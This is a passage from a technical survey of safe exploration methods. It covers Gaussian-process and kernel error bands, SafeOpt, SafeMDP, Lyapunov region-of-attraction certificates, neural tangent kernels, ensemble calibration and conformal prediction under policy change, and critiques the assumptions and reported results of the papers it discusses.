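σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

With the two features of the earlier example and λ = 1, σ equals the width w. After 99 plays of (1, 0), K is a 99 × 99 matrix of ones, and the similarity of (0.8, 0.6) to every past action is 0.8. The formula gives σ² = 1 − 0.64 × 99/100 ≈ 0.366, so σ is about 0.605, as before.

The same formulas describe a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the kernel. If the noise has variance λ, μ and σ are the function's mean and standard deviation given the readings. Most safety proofs, however, treat the true cost as a fixed unknown function and use the Gaussian process only to calculate μ and σ.

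For a fixed function, the proof needs a counterpart to the bound on the length of the weight vector. The *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of a kernel contains the functions that are linear in its features. They are weighted sums f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) and limits of such sums, and their *RKHS norm* is given by

‖f‖² = Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The designer must know a number B with ‖f‖ ≤ B. A common kernel is the squared-exponential, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ determines how far similarity extends. A single bump of this shape with height 0.5 has norm 0.5. But a Gaussian bump narrower than about 0.71ℓ has no finite norm, whatever its height, so the assumption rules out many of the narrow spikes that made ReLU units so hard to learn. Matérn kernels, which have an adjustable smoothness ν, allow rougher functions.

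### Information gain in place of the number of features

The error band is μ(x) ± βσ(x). If the readings are exact, β can simply be B. For noisy readings, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use

β = B + 4s √( γ_t + 1 + log(1/δ) ),

where s describes the size of the noise. The number γ_t is the *information gain*, the most that t readings can reveal about the function. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) gives a formula equivalent to

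γ_t = max ½ log det( I + K/λ ),

where the maximum is over all choices of t inputs.

For a linear kernel, det(I + K/λ) equals det Λ divided by its starting value, so the information gain is half the log-determinant in the elliptical potential lemma. The 99 safe plays give an information gain of ½ log 100 ≈ 2.3, and the 500 gentle plays after them raise the total to about 3.7. For d features, the lemma bounds γ_t by ½d log(1 + t/(dλ)). Kernel proofs use γ_t wherever the linear proofs use d log t. γ_t determines the width of the band, and a multiple of γ_t bounds the sum of the squared widths. The number of features can therefore be infinite, as long as γ_t grows slowly.

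### SafeOpt

The algorithm SafeOpt, from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, applies these bands to a finite set of decisions. It needs a few decisions known to be safe, a norm bound, and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the unknown function can change. In terms of costs, it certifies a decision x′ if some certified decision x satisfies

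highest plausible cost at x + L · distance(x, x′) ≤ τ.

Among the certified decisions that might be the best or might help certify others, it then tries the one with the widest band.

Sui and colleagues note that the algorithm can also certify decisions directly from the kernel's error band. Suppose the vehicle chooses a speed between 0 and 1, with ℓ = 0.2, B = 2 and a cost limit of 0.5. It has driven at 0.3 so often that the cost there, 0.1, is known almost exactly. The highest plausible cost is 0.49 at a speed of 0.34 and 0.59 at 0.35, so the vehicle may try 0.34 but not 0.35. Once the cost at 0.34 is also known to be 0.1, the vehicle can certify speeds up to about 0.43, because two nearby readings also constrain the slope. The Lipschitz rule does not use this slope information. With L = B/ℓ = 10, as the norm bound implies, each of its steps would cover only 0.04.

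With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never makes an unsafe decision and eventually finds one within ε of the best it can safely reach. A better decision on the far side of a dangerous range remains out of reach, as it did for linear learners. The number of rounds t needed for the second promise satisfies

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C (N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of safely reachable decisions and C depends on the noise. In this paper's notation √β_t multiplies σ, and β_t itself is 2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm.

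These constants make the band very wide. With B = 1, γ_t = 20, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, it extends about 1,600 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. With the same values and noise of size 0.1, the formula used by Berkenkamp and colleagues gives about 3 standard deviations.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most methods of this kind because they discretise the domain and need an extra critical hyperparameter to exploit regularity. It proposes choosing safe points directly from the Gaussian process instead.

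### States that the vehicle has to reach and leave

SafeOpt can jump from any decision to any other, but a vehicle has to drive between states. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, add this restriction. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. It visits a state only if

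- the error bands certify it as safe,
- one action leads there from the states that are already certified and accessible, and
- a path through certified states leads back.

The last condition matters in a narrow aisle where the vehicle can't turn around, because it would get stuck at the end even if the whole aisle were free of obstacles. SafeMDP provably explores everything it can safely reach and leave, up to a chosen accuracy. Turchetta and colleagues demonstrated it on terrain maps for a rover. The guarantee covers exploration, not reward. It requires a finite map and deterministic, known motion.

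*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps this setting but speeds up the calculations and adds a guarantee on reward. The time needed to update a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. The paper's algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates each cell of the map by a weighted average of the readings within a radius r, so it only updates a few running sums after each reading. It assumes the Lipschitz constant is known but does not need a bound on the RKHS norm.

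The band includes a permanent error of up to L·r because the average uses readings from neighbouring cells. In a test on Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues set L = 0.08 and r = 1, measured safety by the tangent of the slope, and set the limit at 29 degrees, a tangent of 0.554. To certify a neighbouring cell, the algorithm must subtract 0.08 from this limit for the permanent error and another 0.08 for the distance. Even with unlimited data, the rover can extend its safe area only from cells with an estimated slope below about 21.5 degrees. The reward guarantee also includes an error that more data cannot remove. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the policy's value may fall short of the best safe policy's by slightly more than 16, and the highest possible value is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

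CoLSafe-MDP had no violations in this test and explored in 0.79 seconds, compared with one violation and 10.73 seconds for the Gaussian-process baseline. Murali and colleagues report that it certified 1,979 safe states, compared with the baseline's 674. But the map had only 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct safe cells. They also reused L = 0.08 from a synthetic grid, so the theorem does not apply to the rover if the real terrain changes faster than that.

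### A neural policy with a kernel model of the dynamics

Berkenkamp and colleagues allow the policy to be a neural network because their statistical assumptions concern only the dynamics. They write the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where x is the state, u is the action, h is a known physical model and g is its unknown error, which they learn with a Gaussian process. The policy needs no error band, since a computer can evaluate it exactly at any state. The safety theorem for SOOPER also makes statistical assumptions about the dynamics but not the policy.

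Here safety means that the system stays in a *region of attraction*, a set of states where the policy keeps the system and eventually brings it to a goal. To verify this, the learner uses a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If every step from a state with v(x) ≤ c reduces v, then v never rises above c, so the system never leaves the set of states where v(x) ≤ c.

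The learner doesn't know the next state exactly, so it calculates the highest plausible value u_n of v after one step. It also can't check infinitely many states. It therefore checks a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, and at each grid point requires

u_n(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δ τ, with L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

The constants L_v, L_f and L_π bound how fast the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy change. If the inequality holds at every grid point with v(x) ≤ c, then the whole set {x : v(x) ≤ c} is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. Very close to the goal, v is smaller than the correction L_Δτ, so the inequality cannot hold there and the designer has to rely on a controller already known to be stable.

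The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. If L_v and L_f are 1, L_π is 5, and v drops by 0.07 per step under the worst plausible dynamics, then L_Δ is 7 and τ must be below 0.01. For state variables that range from 0 to 1, the grid then has about 10,000 points with two variables, 1.6 billion with four and 700 trillion with six. A policy network with a Lipschitz bound of 243 would need a grid 35 times finer in each direction.

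The safety theorem holds for any calibrated model, but the guarantee that the safe region grows depends on the kernel assumption. Unlike earlier ways of tuning controllers, the method doesn't require resetting the system after each trial, but its exploration theorem assumes that the learner can drive the system to any state in the current safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit exploration in practice. At the border of the region, the learner switches to the current certified policy, which acts as a backup, much like a shield.

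The exploration theorem applies to an idealised algorithm that finds the best policy at every update, which the researchers call intractable in general. Their practical version improves the network by gradient descent and then checks it, which keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee. They tested it on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, using a policy network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The prior model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the safe region was much larger and the pendulum had never fallen.

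This experiment, however, uses β = 2, which gives confidence bands that hold for each state separately rather than for all states at once. For a single Gaussian quantity, two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases. At that rate, an average of 500 out of 10,000 grid points would lie outside their bands, so the theorem does not guarantee the absence of falls observed in the experiment.

### Unknown and random dynamics

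The methods so far assume deterministic motion. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) allows random motion and requires no prior model of the dynamics. The learner picks a control from a family with a few adjustable parameters, runs it many times, and estimates how the state is distributed at each moment. Kernel regression then predicts, for untried controls, the probability that the state is safe and the probability that the run ends where the operator can reset the system. The learner tries only controls for which conservative estimates of both probabilities are high enough.

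The method needs no model, but it depends on resets. It also requires one control known to be safe, one known to end in the reset region, smooth dynamics, and known bounds on the norms of the safety and reset probabilities. If the designer overestimates these bounds, exploration is slower but still safe.

The formal constraint applies to each moment separately, so the guarantee is weaker than one that covers whole runs. For example, if a different tenth of the runs is outside the safe region at each of ten moments, the probability of being safe is 90% at every moment, but every run is unsafe at some point.

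The theorem also requires many runs of each control, at least of order N^((2ν+n)/(2ν−n)) for N controls, a state with n components and smoothness ν. With n = 4, ν = 7, 1,000 controls and constants set to one, this is about 250,000 runs per control. In their experiments, Brogat-Motte and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 200 simulated runs. With a required probability of 90%, the mean squared error of the learned safety map was 0.70, compared with 0.002 without the safety limits, because the limits kept the learner to a small part of the control space.

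### A very wide network as a kernel

So far the kernel has replaced a network as the model of costs or dynamics. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) comes from the network itself. Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for weights θ, and θ₀ its random starting weights. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

The right-hand side is linear in the weight changes. Its features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. The NTK is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, up to scaling.

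The network f = v·relu(ux) with u = v = 1 outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5. If both weights increase by 0.01, the true output is 0.51005 and the linear approximation around the initial weights gives 0.51. If both increase by 0.5, the true output is 1.125 and the approximation gives 1.0. In a network with m hidden units and the usual scaling, each weight has to move only about 1/√m as far to change the output by the same amount. The approximation error then shrinks roughly like 1/√m, so it is about 100 times smaller with 10,000 units than with one.

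NeuralUCB, introduced in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), uses this idea for bandits. It starts from a network with two mirrored halves whose outputs cancel. In each round it does the following:

1. It predicts the reward of every available action with the current network.
2. It adds a bonus proportional to √(gᵀZ⁻¹g), where g is the gradient at that action and Z plays the part of Λ, with gradients as features.
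3. It takes the action with the highest total and retrains the network by gradient descent on all data.

This is the linear algorithm with gradients in place of φ. Its regret over T rounds is of order d̃√T, up to logarithmic factors, where the *effective dimension* d̃ measures how many directions in the gradient features matter for the inputs that occur. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) replaces the bonus with random sampling and obtains regret of the same order. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) notes that the effective dimension and the information gain are the same up to logarithmic factors.

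NeuralUCB bounds regret but has no cost constraint. A safe version could use the same kind of confidence band for costs and assume the highest cost within it, but this would require a known bound on the true cost function's norm under the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and a network wide enough for the linear approximation to hold.

### How fast information gain grows

How useful these guarantees are depends on how fast γ_T grows with the number of readings T. For a linear kernel, the potential lemma gives order d log T. *Bayesian Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits* (2023) lists the rates for squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, where d is now the input dimension. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) shows that the Matérn rate is tight up to logarithmic factors.

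On inputs of length 1, a ReLU network's tangent kernel is about as rough as a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, and these inputs form a sphere with d − 1 dimensions. Putting both numbers into the Matérn rate suggests, but does not prove, a rate of T^((d−1)/d) for the tangent kernel.

| Kernel | Growth of γ_T, leading factor | Power of T for d = 2 | Power of T for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log T | 0 | 0 |
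| Squared-exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | 0 | 0 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | T^(d/(2ν+d)) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| ReLU tangent kernel | T^((d−1)/d) | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The zero exponent for the squared-exponential kernel is misleading because, with 20 input dimensions, the rate is (log T)²¹, which exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10⁴¹. Below that point, the bound allows every observation to be as informative as the first, so it doesn't show that past data help predict outcomes at new inputs.

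A regret bound of order γ_T√T is useful only if γ_T grows more slowly than √T. The exploration theorems for SafeOpt and for the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues have the same threshold, because they require the number of measurements divided by γ_T² to keep growing. Matérn kernels meet this condition only if 2ν > d, where ν is the smoothness and d is the number of inputs, so a problem with 20 inputs needs ν above 10. With γ_T of order T^0.95, the regret bound for the ReLU kernel would be of order T^1.45, which is larger than the order-T regret of making the worst choice in every round.

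Growth can be slower than in these worst cases. When the set of decisions is finite, as in SafeOpt, γ_T eventually grows only logarithmically, though possibly not until the readings far outnumber the decisions. The effective dimension is also small if the inputs that occur vary in only a few directions. As with linear models, fast growth slows exploration but does not make it unsafe.

### What a network loses when its weights barely move

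The network's architecture and random starting weights fix the tangent kernel before training begins. Training can then change how much weight each feature gets, but it can't create new features.

Suppose the vehicle has 20 sensor readings, and its cost depends on a single combination of them, the distance to the nearest shelf. Ordinary training can align the hidden units with this combination, which reduces the problem to essentially one input. But the tangent kernel of a wide network with Gaussian initial weights depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all 20 directions alike. The worst-case information gain therefore stays at the rate for 20 inputs, even though 19 directions are irrelevant to the cost.

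If the weights move far, the network may find the right combination, but the linear approximation around θ₀ no longer holds. The theorem for very wide networks therefore applies to a setting without the feature learning that makes networks attractive for sensor data.

### Learning only the last layer

Last-layer methods separate feature learning from safe learning. The designer first trains a network on earlier data. The learner then uses the outputs of the last hidden layer as features φ(x) and adjusts only the output weights. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) also explores using last-layer features, but it continues to train the network that produces them. It contrasts this approach with NeuralUCB, which must invert a matrix with a row for every weight in the network. For a network with a million weights, that matrix has 10¹² entries, while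 the matrix for 64 last-layer features has 4,096.

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one time step to the next. The method assumes that the hidden state x evolves exactly as the pre-trained network predicts and that the true output is θ⋆ᵀx, with unknown weights θ⋆. Bayesian linear regression updates the estimate of θ⋆ after every reading. The error band has the same form as for linear models.

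Only the output weights are uncertain, so the controller can predict the hidden state without error and check the band at every step of its plan. It compares a pessimistic plan, which is safe for all plausible weights, with an optimistic one. If their predicted costs differ by more than a threshold, it explores by following a safe plan through states where the band is still wide. Otherwise it pursues its goal.

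The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the outputs always stay within their limits, that a safe plan always exists, and that each exploration phase ends after finitely many iterations. The cost of the pessimistic plan is then at most 2LεH higher than that of the best plan that keeps a small margin from the limits. Here L bounds how fast the cost changes with the output, ε is the chosen accuracy, and H is the planning horizon. The proof also requires a bound on the error of the initial guess and a set of states in which the controller can safely remain.

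Boca de Giuli and colleagues tested the method on a simulated district heating system over one day. The network had six hidden states, and the controller had to learn 14 output weights. It stayed within the limits, and its costs were comparable to those of a controller given the true weights. However, both controllers took their hidden layers from the same network, so the experiment did not test what happens when the features are wrong.

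### When the frozen features are wrong

If the designer trained the vehicle's network in a warehouse without glass doors, the network may give the same feature vector, (1, 0), to an open aisle and to an aisle with a closed glass door, in which case no choice of output weights can distinguish the two. After 99 drives down the open aisle at an estimated cost of 0.1, the band is 0.2 and the highest plausible cost is 0.3. The vehicle certifies the aisle with the glass door using the same 0.3, although that aisle's true cost is 1.

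The theorem's premise fails in this example, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. Widening the band to account for misspecification would restore the guarantee, but the error here is close to 1, and a band wide enough to cover it would be too wide to certify anything.

Retraining the hidden layers can provide better features, but the new features again depend on the noise in the old readings. The designer can avoid this by fitting the features to one set of data and restarting the regression with fresh readings. The noise bound then holds for the new features if the true cost is linear in them. Checking the predictions against held-out data can reveal that the cost is not linear in the features, but only in the parts of the warehouse where the vehicle has already collected readings.

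## How a network's uncertainty is estimated and calibrated

Regression with fixed features or a kernel provides the error bands that the safety proofs use. It provides no such bands for a network that keeps learning its features, so the designer has to estimate the network's uncertainty another way. Whether a safety theorem still applies depends on how "calibrated" is defined.

### Two meanings of calibration

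Suppose that after n episodes a network predicts the next state as μₙ(s, a) and attaches an uncertainty σₙ(s, a) to the prediction. Let f(s, a) be the true next state apart from noise. Wendl and colleagues call the model calibrated if there are multipliers βₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, a) for every state s, every action a and every episode n.

The safety proofs depend on this strong sense of calibration, in which a single δ applies to the whole training run and to all states, including those the vehicle has never visited.

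Most methods for neural networks aim at *average calibration*. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) requires that for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of observed outcomes fall below the predicted p-quantile. A 90% band then contains 90% of new outcomes from the same source. But this fraction is an average over inputs, so the band can miss every outcome at some inputs.

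For example, suppose the network predicts that the vehicle will stop within 1.2 metres everywhere, and this limit should hold in 90% of cases. The designer tests it on 1,000 held-out readings, 900 from dry concrete and 100 from a polished strip in front of a loading door. The vehicle stops within about 1.0 metre on concrete but needs 1.6 metres on the strip. The limit holds for exactly 90% of the readings, as it should. However, the fastest route to the goal crosses the strip, and the prediction makes that route look safe. If the vehicle takes that route, the limit is wrong every time the vehicle brakes on the strip.

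No amount of data can establish strong calibration without an assumption about f, because two floors that differ only at a spot the vehicle has never visited produce the same data. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes strong calibration and notes that this holds for dynamics with a bounded norm in a known RKHS. For neural networks, it mentions only that one can recalibrate one-step predictions. Wendl and colleagues also refer to recalibration after training and cite Kuleshov and colleagues' method, which provides average calibration.

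### Ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks

A *deep ensemble* estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks. The recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Build M networks (five by default), each of which outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for every input.
2. Start each from different random weights and train it on all the data in a different order, maximising the probability that its predicted Gaussian assigns to the observed outcomes.
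3. Combine the predictions into one mean and one variance.

The combined mean μ is the average of the μ_m, and the combined variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ)².

The first term estimates noise in the outcomes. The second measures how much the networks disagree and serves as an estimate of *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data. If five networks predict braking distances of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the noise term is 0.01 and the disagreement term is 0.004. The epistemic standard deviation is the square root of the disagreement term, about 0.06 metres.

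The networks usually agree near the training data because they all fit the same readings. Further away, their predictions depend more on the random starting weights and tend to differ, but this isn't guaranteed. If none of the five was trained on data from the polished strip, all of them may predict 1.0 metre there. The disagreement is then zero, and no finite multiplier β can widen the band to contain the true value.

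Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious when or why an ensemble should give good uncertainty estimates. They support the method with experiments. On a toy problem with 20 noisy readings of a cubic curve, combining networks improved the estimates, especially far from the readings. In other tests, ensembles were more uncertain about inputs from unfamiliar distributions. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, a common way to make ensemble members differ. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and the results were worse.

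A *Bayesian neural network* starts with a prior probability distribution over its weights and updates it with the data. Computing this update exactly is intractable for neural networks, so researchers use approximations such as sampling or fitting a simpler distribution to the weights. A popular approximation is Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction many times with different randomly chosen units switched off, then uses the mean of the results as the prediction and their variance as a measure of uncertainty.

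With exact Bayesian updating, if f were drawn from the prior, 90% credible sets would contain it in 90% of such draws. This guarantee averages over many possible warehouses, whereas a safety proof concerns the one where the vehicle drives. Even this guarantee can fail in practice because, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out, the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on the approximation and on whether the prior is correct.

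### Recalibration after training

Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities by comparing them with held-out outcomes. The method of Kuleshov and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each held-out case, compute the probability that the network assigned to an outcome at or below the observed one.
2. For each level p, count the fraction of cases in which this probability was at most p.
3. Fit an increasing curve R that maps each predicted level to the observed fraction.
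4. Pass all future predicted probabilities through R.

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95% quantile, R maps 0.95 to 0.80. To get a limit that holds in 95% of cases, the designer uses the predicted quantile at the level that R maps to 0.95.

Given enough independent data from the same source, the corrected predictions are calibrated on average, whatever network produced them. But R takes only the predicted probability as input, not the state or the action. In the braking example, the 1.2-metre limit already holds in 90% of cases, so R leaves it unchanged. R would raise the 99% limit to about 1.6 metres, both on dry concrete and on the strip. If the strip supplied less than 1% of the held-out readings, even the corrected 99% limit could fail there every time.

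Kuleshov and colleagues tested several methods on eight public datasets, holding out a random quarter of each for testing. They measured calibration error as a sum of squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies, so zero is perfect. Errors ranged from 0.027 to 0.242 for deep ensembles and from 0.043 to 0.205 for approximate Bayesian networks. Recalibrating the Bayesian networks reduced their errors to between 0.015 and 0.065. Because the test cases were a random sample of the same data, these results describe average calibration on inputs similar to the training data.

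*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applies recalibration to agents that plan with a learned dynamics model. After each round of experience, the agent splits its data, trains the model on one part, fits R on the other, and plans with the corrected model. The paper proves that, with finitely many states, a policy's average value under the model equals its true average value, provided the model is calibrated for the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. Data from an earlier policy do not ensure this calibration.

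Even when its premise holds, the theorem guarantees little about individual decisions. Suppose a vehicle following some policy touches an obstacle in 1% of its steps. A model that ignores the current state and action and always predicts the policy's long-run frequencies is calibrated in the required sense and gives the correct average cost. But it would predict a 1% chance of contact even when the vehicle is moving at full speed half a metre from a shelf.

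In the experiments, recalibration increased reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent needed half as many samples as the previous leading method. In a supermarket ordering task, recalibration reduced the sum of wasted goods and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units, although waste alone rose from 3,148 to 7,466. Neither experiment tested whether the agent stayed within a safety limit.

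### The conformal threshold

*Conformal prediction* uses a finite number of held-out cases to construct a band with a stated coverage. The designer chooses a score that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the error divided by σ, and computes it for N held-out cases. The designer then seeks a threshold q that the next score will exceed with probability at most α.

The derivation assumes that the N held-out scores and the new score are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if one reorders them. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest held-out score is therefore k/(N + 1). This must be at least 1 − α, so the designer sets

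k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The value q is the k-th smallest held-out score, where k is rounded up to a whole number. For 99 scores and α = 0.1, k is 90. The band for a new prediction is μ ± qσ.

If k is larger than N, there is no finite threshold. The designer therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 held-out cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

The proof doesn't assume anything about the network. If its predictions are poor, the scores are large and the band is wide. But the stated probability is an average over both new inputs and possible sets of calibration data. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter version for independent data that holds for the calibration data actually collected, with probability 1 − δ. It replaces α by

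α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold becomes the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st. Coverage is still an average over inputs, so the band can fail everywhere on the polished strip.

One remedy is to calibrate separately for different kinds of places. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses what the robot perceives around it to set the width of the band. In its simulations, the robot slowed down in regions of high uncertainty and reached all its subgoals without colliding. A variant without the perceptual information could not distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones. However, in the planar-robot simulation, both the calibration data and the coverage tests excluded transitions that ended in a collision. Local calibration also needs data from comparable places, and a safe learner may not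 be allowed to collect that data until it has a reliable band.

### From one step to a whole training run

Coverage of 99% per step allows an average of ten misses over a drive of 1,000 steps. To get a 99% chance of no misses over the whole drive, the designer can use a *union bound*, by which the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. The error rate per step must then be 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001, which requires at least 99,999 calibration points. Steps from the same drive are usually correlated, so collecting that many suitable points could take nearly as many drives.

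Scoring whole drives requires far less data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues score each run by its largest prediction error. If the designer scores each drive this way, 99 calibration drives are enough for a band that contains the entire next drive with 99% probability.

The strong sense, however, requires the bands to hold in every episode. For a million drives and δ = 0.05, a union bound allows an error rate of 0.00000005 per drive. Guaranteeing that rate takes at least 19,999,999 calibration drives, 20 times as many as in the training run. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the states that occur in those drives, and the policy would have to stay the same throughout.

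### When the policy changes

Each time a learning vehicle updates its policy, the states it visits change. Suppose a 99% band fails at every step on the polished strip and nowhere else, and the old policy spends 1% of its steps there. If the new policy spends 30% of its steps on the strip, the band fails in 30% of steps. Other road users can add to the shift. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a pedestrian's decision to cross depends on how aggressively the car accelerates. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the term *endogenous distribution shift* for changes that the controller causes.

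Using the bands to choose a policy creates a further problem because, as in the linear case, the learner favours options that look safe by chance. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that conformal methods can provide valid bands for any policy fixed in advance, but that using those bands to select a policy invalidates the coverage guarantee.

One way to adapt calibration data from an old policy to a new one is to reweight it. If the new policy makes an action twice as likely as the old one did, each case with that action counts twice. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) does this for contextual bandits, in which each case is a single decision.

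Prinster and colleagues use reweighting to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. Their method caps the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies assign to an action. It starts from the safe policy and raises the cap as long as the reweighted risk, with a correction for limited data, stays within the user's tolerance. To respect the cap, the agent draws actions from one of the policies and randomly rejects some of them. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays within the tolerance if the calibration procedure is stable and the losses are smooth, even without a correct model of the environment. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules.

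Reweighting becomes difficult for long drives because the ratios multiply. If each of 50 actions is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the whole drive is about 117 times as likely, and a few such drives can dominate the estimate. If the old policy never takes an action, its data contain no examples of that action to reweight.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead widen the band before each policy update. If q is the threshold for the current policy, the radius for the next policy is q plus a margin proportional to the largest change in the control inputs. The proportionality factor follows from known limits on how strongly the vehicle and the other agents react. The margin depends on the next policy, which in turn depends on the radius. To resolve this, they assume that the margin is at most κ times the change in the radius, with κ below 1. When q is smaller than the current radius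 r, the new radius is then

r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation of a quadcopter among five others, the radius r started at 8 metres. With q at about 1.31 metres and κ at 0.6, the first update reduced the radius to 3.82 metres. After five updates it was about 1.02 metres.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over each batch of calibration runs, the next policy is safe in at least a fraction 1 − α of its runs. The probability δ applies to each update separately. In the experiments α was 0.1, so the guarantee allowed up to a tenth of runs to be unsafe. The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3. The radius also converged in the quadcopter simulation, where κ was 0.6, but the proof does not cover that case.

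In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the prediction deliberately ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car. Coverage stayed at the 90% target with the margin. With recalibration after every update but no margin, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the radius stabilised. Coverage also fell to near zero with a threshold fixed in advance. In the quadcopter simulation, no method had any collisions, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid them.

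*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin and assumes a known bound on how much the score can increase between any two policies. This bound is an assumption about the environment, so conformal prediction is less general when it must cover policy changes.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares other methods, which offer weaker guarantees. Some recalibrate repeatedly until policy and data are consistent. One of these provably converges under certain conditions but does not guarantee coverage after each update. Another method, AdaptNC, adjusts its scores and thresholds online and guarantees only the long-run average rate of misses. Long-run coverage of 99% allows ten misses in a row after 990 correct predictions, and all ten could occur on the first drive over the polished strip.

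### Measurements on a legged robot

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, uses an ensemble's disagreement as σ, and they report that this gave reliable uncertainty estimates in their experiments. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) found much poorer calibration in another ensemble, which predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's developers use the disagreement between its five members as a penalty when training policies and don't claim that it provides calibrated bands.

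Singh measured how often the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction. For a calibrated Gaussian, this rate is 68%. For the published model, it was 16% for one-step predictions and 4.6% over 100-step forecasts. To reach 68%, the model's standard deviations would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large over 100 steps. A safety band with β = 2 would therefore contain fewer than 68% of the true values even one step ahead.

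Part of the problem is that the five members share most of their network. For each member, 89% of the parameters are identical to those of the others, so the members tend to make the same errors. The published code also feeds the average prediction back to all members after every step, which prevents their disagreement from building up over a forecast. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on episodes left out of their training data:

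| Ensemble | Test data | Factor needed at 1 step | Factor needed over 100 steps | Coverage over 100 steps, separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model, five members | all ten episodes, possibly seen in training | 6.6 | 31 | 33% |
| Retrained, five members with shared parts | two unseen episodes | 2.6 | 13 | 46% |
| Retrained, five members with shared parts | ten episodes, each left out once | – | – | 42% |
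| Five independent networks | two unseen episodes | – | – | 60% |
| Three independent networks | ten episodes, each left out once | – | – | 48% |
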